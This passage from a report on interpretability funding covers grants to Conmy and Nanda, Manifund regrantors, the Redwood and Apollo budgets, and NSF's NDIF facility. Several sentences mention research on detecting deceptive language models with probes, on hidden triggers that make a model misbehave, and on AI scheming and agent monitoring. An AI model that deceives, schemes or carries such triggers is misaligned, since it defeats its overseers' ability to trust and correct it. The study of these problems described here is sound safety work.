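Conmy's proposal was much narrower. He had co-written *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and certain attention heads, called name movers, raise its probability. But other heads lower it, which is odd for a model trained to predict the next word. Conmy was investigating why these "negative name movers" exist.

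The fund gave Arthur Conmy $52,000 in July 2023 to work on mechanistic interpretability with Neel Nanda for six months. Conmy's earlier research and Nanda's record as a mentor impressed the fund's managers, according to AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Arthur Conmy* (2023). They mentioned *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which Wes Gurnee had written under Nanda's guidance. Conmy and his team produced a paper early in the grant period. That is more than most small grants produce so soon, although Conmy had started on the problem before the money arrived.

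Nanda received $70,000 from Open Philanthropy for independent interpretability research. The grant's stated aim, to improve human understanding of neural networks, is too general to compare with any particular result. He later joined Google DeepMind, where he leads the mechanistic interpretability team, according to Manifund's *Neel Nanda*. He also became a grantmaker.

### Manifund's named grantmakers

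Manifund is a website that gives experts, called regrantors, budgets to donate to projects of their choice. It publishes each grant with the regrantor's name, the amount and often the reasons for it. By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

In the budget year that ran from April 2025 to June 2026, the clearest interpretability grants were:

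- $18,000 for TransformerLens, a software library for examining language models' activations, from Nanda, Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen
- $7,000 from Nanda for SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders, and other projects by its developers, Decode Research
- $7,000 from Gavin Leech for a project that included interpretability of models that control robots
- $2,000 from Nanda for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision
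- $900 from Kidd to help a student present mechanistic interpretability work at a conference

These grants come to about $35,000, less than 2% of the $2.0 million that regrantors gave away that year. Four regrantors also gave $10,000 each to Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, but that money was for a project on democratic oversight of AI. Including it would raise the share to just under 4%.

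Nanda's largest grant was $200,000 to Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. He gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship, partly because he thought it had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem". In 2026 he gave $15,000 and $5,400 to two interpretability research projects. If he applies the same test to interpretability, he may have found fewer projects there that larger funders had overlooked.

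Manifund counts as an outside funder because no frontier lab controls its money. But Nanda, who chooses some of the interpretability projects it funds, heads a lab's interpretability team. His role is much like Olah's in the 2021 call, where Olah helped decide what to support. Nanda also created TransformerLens, so he has a personal connection to one of the projects he funded. The public can see that Nanda made these choices, but not who the Leap Labs advisor was.

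### The S-Process and the closures of 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a procedure called the S-Process to divide funding decisions among several people. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. A donor who knows little about neural networks can therefore rely on an interpretability researcher's ranking without reading every proposal. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if two funders support a $400,000 project, one giving away $9 million in total would pay $300,000 and one giving away $3 million would pay $100,000.

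Grantmakers have used this method to distribute more than $100 million across all causes, according to *Closing the LTFF*. A new programme, Lightcone Commons, also uses it and expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Its funders include Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund will give projects up to three quarters of its remaining balance, mainly through that round, and its managers will make the final decisions about the fund's share.

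The managers closed the fund partly because they had other work they considered more valuable. Many of the grants that most excited the manager who wrote the announcement, including grants to individuals and companies, had also created legal difficulties for the fund's parent charity. Interpretability research had benefited from the fund's willingness to make such grants, since Conmy was funded as an individual and Rumbelow's money went towards starting a company.

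The rest of the balance, about $1 million, will go towards starting a successor called the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds has given it full-time staff, and anyone can still apply. EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000 and plans to publish quarterly reports on what the fund supports and why. It argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders do not make grants that small.

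Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund but will not use that evaluation to judge the successor, because the team and scope have changed.

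## General support for Redwood Research and Apollo Research

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research and Apollo Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each more than it gave any of the researchers with single grants. Redwood, which started in Berkeley, California, in 2021, received $25.42 million in general support. Apollo, which started in 2023, received $3.7 million. Both did well-known interpretability research, but only part of the money went to it.

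Open Philanthropy gave Redwood four general support grants totalling $9.42 million in 2021. Nick Beckstead, who also ran the call for alignment proposals that year, investigated them. Open Philanthropy added $10.7 million in August 2022, to cover 18 months, and another $5.3 million in June 2023. It described Redwood as an institution working on AI alignment and did not mention interpretability in any of the grant descriptions.

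Good Ventures records a further $1.1 million for Redwood to collaborate with outside researchers on projects related to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. The description of this project grant does not mention interpretability either, so the narrow, middle and wide totals exclude it.

Redwood did more than research. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Redwood Research Group*, which draws on tax filings, lists three programmes: Constellation, an office Redwood shared with other organisations; MLAB, a month-long machine learning course for future alignment researchers; and research on interpretability and on adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail.

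### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Arthur Conmy co-wrote Redwood's best-known interpretability paper before his Long-Term Future Fund grant. The paper is about GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with public weights and 144 attention heads. Given an unfinished sentence about Mary and John that stops just before naming the person John gives a drink to, the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". It ranked the correct name higher in 99.3% of 100,000 similar sentences.

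In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads responsible by working backwards from the answer, using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with what the same head had produced for a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement reach only one chosen destination, such as the final scores for each word. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, that head had been sending useful information to that destination. After finding the heads that affect the answer directly, they searched for the heads that affect those heads, and so on back through the network.

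In their explanation, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Other heads use that information to steer the name movers away from "John", so they copy the remaining name. The circuit has 26 heads, including those that support or oppose these steps.

The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of the attention heads outside it with averages. The gap between the two names' scores fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original gap. They left the layers between the attention layers unchanged and acknowledged that they did not understand what those layers contributed.

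The circuit did much worse on a test of whether it was complete. The researchers switched off the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and compared the results. These stayed close for randomly chosen heads, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging choices, they found a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original preference. The full model was evidently using components the researchers had missed. They had already seen a sign of this when switching off all the name movers reduced the preference by only 5%, because other heads took over their function.

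The explanation did help Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John there instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

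Researchers were still using the task in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it partly because *Interpretability in the Wild* had given researchers something to compare their results with.

All five authors listed Redwood as an affiliation, and one, Jacob Steinhardt, also worked at Berkeley. They thanked colleagues for feedback in the acknowledgements but named no funder, so the paper's only connection to Open Philanthropy's money is through their employer.

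### Causal scrubbing

Redwood also wanted a number for how good an explanation was. It developed a method called causal scrubbing, which relies on the fact that any explanation implies that parts of the network ignore certain differences between inputs. Suppose someone claims that a head only registers whether a name has appeared before. Its output for one sentence should then be interchangeable with its output for any other sentence in which a name has appeared before. Researchers make random swaps of this kind wherever the explanation permits them, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. A natural score is

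share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L is the average prediction error: L_model for the untouched model, L_scrubbed after the swaps, and L_random for predictions that ignore the input. If the untouched model's error is 2, the error after the swaps is 3 and the error of uninformed predictions is 4, the explanation recovers 50%.

The score is informative only if the explanation also simplifies the network. Someone who claims that every detail of the input matters to every part of the network permits no swaps, and so scores 100% without explaining anything.

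Redwood applied the test to various explanations that researchers had proposed over the years. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, and Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, recall that the scores were unimpressive, even for explanations they had thought were good.

Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion by studying how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this behaviour because it mattered a good deal to the models' overall accuracy, whereas he thought other researchers tended to pick behaviours that looked easy to explain. He separated the effects of single words from those of word combinations, and read a great deal of web text to see what each part was doing. He found many overlapping rules of thumb, some of which depended on details such as capital letters. He could see no way to reproduce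 the models' predictions except by training another model.

Greenblatt complained that researchers in the field would find one mechanism behind a behaviour and present it as the explanation, without measuring how much of the behaviour it accounted for. This criticism mostly does not apply to Wang and colleagues, who reported both the 87% figure and the failed completeness test. But they had chosen a task with an obvious algorithm. Greenblatt's results suggest that much of what a language model does may be messier, although they came from very small models and Redwood never published most of them.

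### REMIX and the end of the programme

In late 2022 Redwood ran the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), a bootcamp where several dozen mostly junior people applied interpretability methods to language models. The idea was attractive because circuit analysis takes a lot of human labour, and a model contains many small behaviours that a newcomer could investigate. Redwood left much of its interpretability research from this period unpublished, so outsiders have little basis for judging what the participants found.

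During a week's break in the REMIX bootcamp in December 2022, Shlegeris spent time alone in the classroom wondering whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and became more sceptical. Greenblatt says he was already much more pessimistic before the bootcamp began.

The low causal scrubbing scores and the "is" and "was" results were part of the reason. The two also went through the problems they hoped interpretability would solve and kept finding easier solutions that did not require a human-readable explanation of the network. In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give researchers an advantage over black-box methods. For one of these, detecting hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, it tried complicated techniques and found that simple ones worked better. Redwood then moved on to other safety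 work.

ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a summary of the organisation's tax filings, shows that four technical staff members left between June and November 2023. One of them, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, later worked at Apollo.

Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have done interpretability research at all, and Greenblatt finds that view reasonable. Both are judging the work in hindsight and against ambitious goals for AI safety. Shlegeris also credits the paper on GPT-2 small with advancing the field, if only by showing that explanations would not be as neat as people hoped. He still believes interpretability research is worth doing for other reasons.

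### Apollo's grants

Apollo began as interest in interpretability at Redwood was fading. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records $1,535,480 in June 2023 for the startup costs of a new organisation that would study how to evaluate AI models, "with a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive", and do some governance research. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* records another $2,178,700 in May 2024 for general support. Its description begins with evaluations and lists interpretability after them.

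Donors on Manifund gave Apollo a further $339,409 to expand its research on interpretability and behavioural evaluations, according to Manifund's list of transactions. Two gifts, of $200,000 and $100,000, made up 88% of the total.

Apollo saw behavioural evaluations and interpretability research as complementary. *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability* explains that Apollo hoped examining a model's internals as well would give stronger assurance than behavioural evaluations alone.

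Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes three interpretability projects. One used probes and other white-box techniques to detect deception by language models. Early results suggested that probes could be one safeguard among several but were not reliable enough alone.

Apollo also took a commission from a large philanthropic donor, which it did not name, to propose a programme supporting mechanistic interpretability. It prepared by surveying the field's unsolved problems, and the survey appeared as a review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Its many authors include David Bau, Martin Wattenberg, Atticus Geiger, Jessica Rumbelow, Neel Nanda and Conmy, all of whom had received grants for interpretability. They were obvious people to ask, but also likely to benefit if the donor followed their advice.

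The remaining project was the most original, and concerned the weights themselves.

### Splitting a network's weights into parts

Even if a sparse autoencoder splits up a model's activations perfectly, researchers still have to work out how the weights turn one set of features into the next. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tried to split up the weights directly, using a method they called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD).

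Put all of a network's weights in one long list, θ. APD looks for a number of lists of the same length, P₁, P₂ and so on, which add up to θ:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is supposed to be one mechanism. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may lie in several layers, but a single P should contain them all. Removing that P should change how the network processes a sentence about the sky, but not a sentence about something else.

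There are endless ways to write θ as a sum, and most of them are useless. APD starts with arbitrary parts and adjusts them to reduce three penalties:

- Faithfulness: the parts should add up to the original weights. The penalty is the average squared difference between θ and the sum.
- Minimality: the network should need only a few parts for any one input. APD estimates how much each part contributed to the output, keeps the few that contributed most, and runs the network with only those. The penalty is the difference between this output and the original one.
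- Simplicity: each part should involve as little machinery as possible. The penalty grows when a part spreads over more layers or does more independent things within a layer.

The researchers tested APD on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The simplest network compresses a list of numbers, most of them zero, into a layer with fewer neurons than numbers and then reconstructs the list, which forces it to use superposition. APD found a separate part for each number. It also succeeded with a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and with one that spreads its computations across layers. In each case, the parts it found matched the known mechanisms with a small error.

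APD fits Olah's requirements in the 2021 call more closely than the grantees' papers did, since it works on the parameters and does not assume in advance what the network computes. But Braun and colleagues had tried it only on toy networks, not on the standard ones Olah wanted. They said the method still needed improvement, including in how much computation it needs and how sensitive it is to its settings. Their results show that the idea can work when a network consists of separate mechanisms, but they are weak evidence that a language model does. Greenblatt's experience with "is" and "was" is some reason to doubt it.

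### What became of Apollo's team and its nonprofit

In December 2024, Apollo was looking for a large funder to help it expand this research. It complained that most interpretability work outside the frontier labs followed the labs' research directions, and offered to become an independent organisation that would improve and criticise the field's methods.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for research on scheming (an AI secretly pursuing its own goals), monitoring AI agents and governance, but does not list an interpretability team. Lee Sharkey, who co-founded Apollo and led its earlier interpretability team, moved to Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. His group there works on APD and a successor method, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. He left Apollo after January 2025, when he was still publishing as a member, and it is unclear how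 many of his colleagues went with him.

Goodfire is not a frontier lab, so in a sense it is the independent group that Apollo wanted, but it relies on investors. Goodfire's *Our Series B* reports that the company raised $150 million, about 40 times what Apollo received from Open Philanthropy, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Philanthropy funded at least part of the early work on APD before venture capital took over. A funder might be pleased with that outcome, although investors will eventually expect the research to earn money.

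Apollo also changed its legal structure. It had operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations on behalf of a project, and in late 2024 it obtained American nonprofit status for its own foundation. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors to build products for monitoring AI agents. The company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. It said the nonprofit would spend its remaining funds on its original mission, but it had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit in the long term.

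Apollo had told foundations from the beginning that it might make this change. The donors' money also paid for research anyone can use, since Apollo published the APD method and its code.

### How much of the money paid for interpretability

The narrow rule gives a strange result here. It counts all $4.05 million of Apollo's grants and Manifund donations, because their descriptions mention interpretability, but none of Redwood's $25.42 million, although Redwood employed the people who found the circuit in GPT-2 small. Adding Apollo's two Open Philanthropy grants to the earlier table of single grants would raise its total from $7.3 million to $11.1 million.

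A better estimate requires several assumptions about Redwood, including one about its office and training courses. In 2022, staff pay accounted for only 40% of Redwood's $12.8 million in spending, according to ProPublica, and the payroll included $234,234 for the head of Constellation's operations. Much of the rest may have gone to the office, but ProPublica's summary does not separate office spending from computing and other research costs. Redwood could plausibly have spent as little as half of each grant on research, or as much as all of it if the office counts as a normal research cost.

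Shlegeris says Redwood began its interpretability work around December 2021. Redwood spent $2.3 million during 2021, so about $7.1 million of the first $9.42 million was left for 2022, assuming that it used Open Philanthropy's money before other donors'. At the 2022 rate of spending, this would have lasted until about the time of the August grant. Redwood was working on both adversarial training and interpretability in those months. The low, middle and high estimates are based on interpretability taking up a third, a half and two thirds of the research. By early 2023, four of the six projects on Redwood's website were about interpretability, which is also two thirds.

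The August 2022 grant covered 18 months. Five of them came before Redwood changed direction if its interpretability work ended with Shlegeris's doubts in December 2022, eight if it continued until the end of March 2023, and eleven if the work on model internals in the first half of 2023 counts. These estimates treat all research in those months as interpretability.

None of the June 2023 grant counts, because it arrived too late. Redwood received less than $10,000 in donations in 2024 and still ended the year with $6.5 million in net assets, more than the whole grant.

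Apollo's staff are easier to identify. Eight people from Apollo co-wrote the APD paper or the review of open problems, including six who worked on the review. Apollo had told Manifund donors that it would probably have 15 to 30 people by the following June if it could raise enough money, according to Manifund's *Apollo Research*. That gives a range from 20% (six of 30) to 53% (eight of 15). These limits are rough, since the headcount was a forecast and a co-author of a review may spend most of her time on something else. The table applies them to the 2024 grant, with one third as the middle value. For the startup grant and the Manifund money, which came when interpretability was more prominent in Apollo's plans, it uses a third, a half and two thirds.

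| Money | Amount ($m) | Low ($m) | Middle ($m) | High ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, 2021 | 9.42 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Redwood, August 2022 | 10.70 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Redwood, June 2023 | 5.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apollo, June 2023 | 1.54 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Apollo, Manifund | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Apollo, May 2024 | 2.18 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **29.47** | **3.7** | **7.2** | **13.7** |

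(Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. For Redwood, research takes half of the money in the low estimate, two thirds in the middle one and all of it in the high one.)

Redwood's interpretability spending is higher than Apollo's in all three columns, and about three times as high in the middle one. So the narrow rule ranks the two organisations in the wrong order, as well as giving the wrong amounts.

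The estimate depends more on whether it includes Redwood's office costs than on when the interpretability work ended. With the other assumptions at their middle values, raising the research share of Redwood's money from half to all of it adds $4.1 million, while moving the end of the interpretability work from December 2022 to June 2023 adds $2.4 million. Even complete records of how Redwood's researchers spent their time would not settle whether to count the rent.

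The middle rule counts all of Apollo's $4.05 million plus the estimate for Redwood, for a total of $9.6 million (range: $6.7 million to $15.3 million). The wide rule gives a total of $29.5 million.

### Was general support a good idea?

Redwood's change of direction is a good argument for general support. It invented a demanding test, found that existing explanations scored poorly on it, and stopped doing mechanistic interpretability research within months. A two-year project grant for that research would have given it a reason to continue until the money ran out, and perhaps to describe the scores more kindly. A funder can agree to change a project grant, but the researchers have to ask, and asking amounts to telling the funder that it chose the wrong subject.

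General support should also save time, because an organisation can write one application instead of several. But in late 2024 Apollo's leaders were still spending a lot of time on fundraising, which left less time for technical work and management. The organisation typically had enough money for about nine months, and its leaders wanted recurring commitments of at least $1 million. The size and length of a grant probably matter as much as whether it is restricted.

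The argument against general support is that funders cannot easily tell what they bought. A donor who gave to Redwood in August 2022 because of its circuit work would have paid for perhaps eight months of interpretability and ten months of other work. If Redwood's judgment was sound, the donor got something better than expected. But that judgment is hard to check because so much of the research behind it is unpublished.

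Open Philanthropy was better placed than other donors to assess Redwood, because two of its staff sat on Redwood's board and could ask what the researchers were doing and why. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, was a director until November 2023 and was treasurer at first. Ajeya Cotra was a director until August 2024. Their seats also created a conflict of interest, because they shared responsibility for an organisation that their employer was supposed to assess from outside.

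Funders could ask each organisation to publish a yearly breakdown of staff time and office costs. This would remove most of the guesswork in the table without restricting how the money is spent, so a group like Redwood would still be free to drop a line of research that was not working.

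## The National Science Foundation's shared facility for inspecting models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a computing facility that lets researchers examine the internals of large language models without owning the machines needed to run them. It hosts open models on shared servers and runs experiments that researchers send over the internet. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds much of the country's academic research, announced $9 million for the project in May 2024. Unlike most individual Open Philanthropy grants, which paid for one group's research, the NSF money funds a facility that other groups can also use.

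### Why so much research uses small models

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run it. At two bytes per weight, a common choice, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte research GPU can hold. A model with 530 billion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes, spread over several machines. A researcher who has the machines must still adapt her experiment to a model whose weights are split across many GPUs.

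Commercial services handle the hardware but return only the model's answer. In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024), David Bau, who leads NDIF, explains that the companies keep the intermediate computations inside the machine for efficiency. Arjun Guha, another of the project's investigators, adds that experiments on a model's internals require running it very differently from how a normal commercial service does. So a company's existing systems would not suit this research even if the company shared them.

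Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, tried to measure the effect on research. They took the 411 works cited in a recent review of interpretability and kept the 184 that were published in 2019 or later and included experiments on open language models. They recorded the largest model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multi-subject, multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40%. The median open model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model researchers studied, and by 2024 that ratio had grown to 10.3.

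The gap is large enough to remain despite some weaknesses in the data, such as reliance on one review's bibliography and on estimated scores for some older models. Its cause is less certain. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be holding researchers back, but some researchers prefer small models. Redwood Research was well funded and still did its best-known circuit work on GPT-2 small, and Paul Christiano had advised against worrying about scale for the time being. A shared facility won't change that preference, but it helps researchers who want to study large models and can't.

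### One experiment, from laptop to server and back

Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a free software library that extends PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. One example in *NNsight and NDIF* sets three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to a high value to test how this affects the model's continuation of "The truth is the".

1. The researcher names the model in her code. NNsight downloads a skeleton of it to her laptop, with the layout and dimensions of every layer but no weights, so the laptop does not need a special chip.
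2. She writes the experiment as a short block of code. One line sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 to a value of 10 at the last word of the prompt. Another line asks to save the model's output. Nothing runs yet, because NNsight only records what each line is supposed to do.
3. At the end of the block, NNsight assembles the recorded steps into a graph, which lists the operations and shows which values each one needs.
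4. The setting "remote=True" sends the graph to NDIF as text. A server there puts it in a queue and passes it to a copy of Llama that is already in memory.
5. NDIF runs the model on the prompt. When the computation reaches layer 16, the software writes 10 into the three neurons and then lets the model continue. It deletes each intermediate value as soon as no remaining operation needs it.
6. The laptop receives the saved output, which contains a score for every possible next word. The researcher picks the word with the highest score.

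Setting the three neurons' activations to 10 changes the model's answer from "truth" to "lie", which is causal evidence that the neurons can reverse the answer. It does not show that they normally represent truth or negation, since 10 may be far above their usual activation on such a sentence.

The graph has a fairly simple formal definition. Let V be the values in the model's own computation and A the operations on them. The researcher's experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′, and two sets of links connect it to the model:

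- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry a value from the model to an operation in the experiment.
- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry a value from the experiment back into the model.

In the Llama example, a setter delivers the altered activations to layer 16 and a getter collects the output. The combined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher cannot feed an activation from layer 20 into layer 5 in the same run, because that activation depends on layer 5. She can do it in two runs, and NNsight lets her send both as one request so that the value doesn't have to be downloaded to her laptop and uploaded again.

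The same method works for more complex experiments, including training a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights. Bau compared NDIF to "running an AI with its head stuck in an MRI machine". Unlike an MRI scanner, which can only observe a brain, NNsight also lets researchers change what happens inside the model, which is its most useful feature.

The graph makes it safer for strangers to share a model. Garçon, an earlier system built by Anthropic, lets the company's staff inspect models on a remote cluster, but it runs whatever code a user writes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes sharing unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF gives users a copy of any weights they want to work with and applies their changes only while their experiment runs, so the next person in the queue gets the original model.

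### What sharing saves

Llama 3.1 405B occupies 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An H200, one of the chips NDIF uses, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a machine with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes and can hold one copy. Suppose such a machine costs $24 an hour, and 20 researchers each need to run the model for two minutes of every hour and spend the rest reading results and fixing their code.

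If each researcher rents a machine, the group pays 20 × $24 = $480 an hour. If they share one, they pay $24, or $1.20 each. The shared machine is busy for 40 minutes of the hour, which leaves some room for uneven demand. More generally, if a machine costs c per hour and each of N researchers keeps it busy for a fraction u of the time, the cost per researcher is

c / N, provided that N × u ≤ 1

Here u is 1/30, so one machine could serve at most 30 people, and the queue would become unpleasant well before that.

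The $24 is an example, and the ratio between the two bills does not depend on it. The saving comes entirely from idle time. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder around the clock has a u close to 1 and would use the whole machine, so sharing would save her nothing and delay everyone else.

An ordinary academic supercomputer does not solve this problem, because it allocates whole machines to a user, who then has to load the model. By contrast, a job on NDIF's servers can last a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

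### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NDIF on activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, replacing the activation for "Louvre" with the one for "Colosseum" makes Llama 3.1 8B output Rome as the Louvre's location. The timed test used 32 sentences like the one about Mary and John in Redwood's study of GPT-2 small.

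| Model | Where it ran | Setup (seconds) | Patching (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Researcher's own allocation | 5.99 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NDIF | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Researcher's own allocation | 43.62 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | NDIF | 0.70 | 2.37 |

NDIF is faster to set up than a researcher's own machine because the model is already loaded, but it is slower at patching because each request has to cross a network. A single experiment on the 70B model takes about 3 seconds on NDIF and 46 on her own machine. But she only has to load the model once, so her machine catches up if she runs many experiments. On these figures, that takes roughly 110 experiments on the 70B model and eight on the 8B model. For anyone who can comfortably run a small model, speed is little reason to use NDIF instead.

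Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. They concluded that remote execution was faster from about 3 billion weights upwards, but this is true only if setup time is included, because the patching itself took longer on NDIF at every size.

In tests, NDIF ran a model normally about as fast as Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed the model's activations, because it edits them on the server, whereas Petals had to send them to the user's computer for editing and then receive them back.

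The most informative test for a shared facility simulated up to 100 users sending small requests to one copy of Llama 3.1 8B within 30 seconds. The median waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waits became less predictable. This is to be expected, since the software at that time handled requests one after another. The developers planned to process several users' prompts together. The test shows that NDIF can handle many users sending small requests, but because no request exceeded 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), it doesn't show how well NDIF performs when several people run large jobs.

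*vLLM-Lens* has since reported that a competing tool extracts activations 10.6 times as fast as one version of NNsight. However, the tool's developers tuned and tested it on the same computer cluster, and they expected a forthcoming version of NNsight to be about as fast on a single machine. They did not test remote execution, which matters most to people without the necessary hardware.

### The award and its instalments

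Bau is the principal investigator, the person responsible for the award. Guha, Jonathan Bell, Carla Brodley and Byron Wallace, all at Northeastern, are co-investigators. Bau's group already had money from Open Philanthropy, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank alongside NSF.

The award covers the computing service, the NNsight library and a national training programme, which Northeastern runs with a network of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF's team page lists three software engineers and a technical outreach manager. Under academic research grants, doctoral students often do this kind of work, then graduate and stop maintaining the software.

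The computers belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* announced that NDIF would use DeltaAI, a new system that would triple the centre's computing capacity for AI. *NNsight and NDIF* names DeltaAI as the main system, while NDIF's website in 2026 credits Delta, an older system at the same centre. NSF supports both systems. The award description lists no planned payments from Northeastern to other institutions, so the $9 million probably leaves out most of the cost of the chips, and the full public cost of NDIF is likely higher.

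NSF made the award as a cooperative agreement running from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. It initially obligated (legally committed itself to pay) $1,609,400, or 18% of the announced $9 million, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. By 12 August 2025, NSF had obligated a total of $6,191,643, or 69%, leaving about $2.8 million still to come.

HigherGov is a company that republishes federal award data, so NSF's own record takes precedence if the two differ. The award number, 2408455, matches the one that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give in their acknowledgements. HigherGov's summary describes the agreement as "worth $6,191,643", which is nearly a third less than the full award.

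Funding in instalments lets NSF check progress before it commits more, but leaves the recipient exposed if the agency's priorities or budget change. By mid-August 2025, NSF had obligated more than twice the roughly $2.9 million that would have been due if the $9 million were spread evenly over four years. Not every cooperative agreement is funded in instalments. AI Analytics lists one for a scientific data network at the University of Tennessee with all $9 million obligated at once.

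The narrow counting rule wrongly excludes NDIF because neither NSF's announcement nor the award description uses the word "interpretability"; they refer to "deep inference" and the inner workings of AI. The middle and wide rules also exclude the award because it is not general support. All three totals therefore leave out $9 million that pays almost entirely for tools to study models' internals. Reporting the award separately is better than changing the rules for one case, but quoting the totals without it understates government funding.

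### Who uses it

Researchers can use NDIF for free if they work at an American institution or have a collaborator who does. NNsight is available worldwide to anyone with suitable hardware. NDIF also offers Workbench, a website for people who would rather not write code.

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists four models as of mid-2026. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", which seems to mean loaded and ready. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, were "warm", so users presumably had to wait for them to load. The facility had 32 GPUs, a modest number for a national facility. One machine had eight H200s, and six machines each had four A40s, a smaller chip.

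Memory probably explains the distinction. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes, and DeepSeek R1 needs about 671 even at one byte per weight. The H200 machine can hold either but not both. This weakens the economic case somewhat, because the big savings come from many people sharing a copy that stays loaded, and the largest models do not always stay loaded.

Some groups without access to NDIF can study the 70B model on their own hardware. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama 3.1 70B using a single machine with four 48-gigabyte cards, which a university department could plausibly own. The experiments included the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate activations into words to show what it would have answered at each layer. NDIF is hardest to replace for models larger than 70B, so a second H200 machine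 might help the field more than several more A40s.

The available models were also getting old. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) invited researchers to join a pilot for loading other models on request. These included checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), which are particularly useful for studying how structure forms inside a network as it learns. NDIF also said it planned to let users deploy any model from Hugging Face.

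It is hard to tell how many people use the facility. NDIF reports more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members in its online chat group, but its list of research contains only 32 papers. The two counts may be from different dates, or the higher one may include papers whose researchers ran NNsight on their own machines. Such papers show that the software NSF paid for is useful, but not that anyone needed the shared servers. NDIF may also miss some papers, since it asks researchers to email the team when they publish. A monthly count of experiments run on each model would measure use much better than either count of papers.

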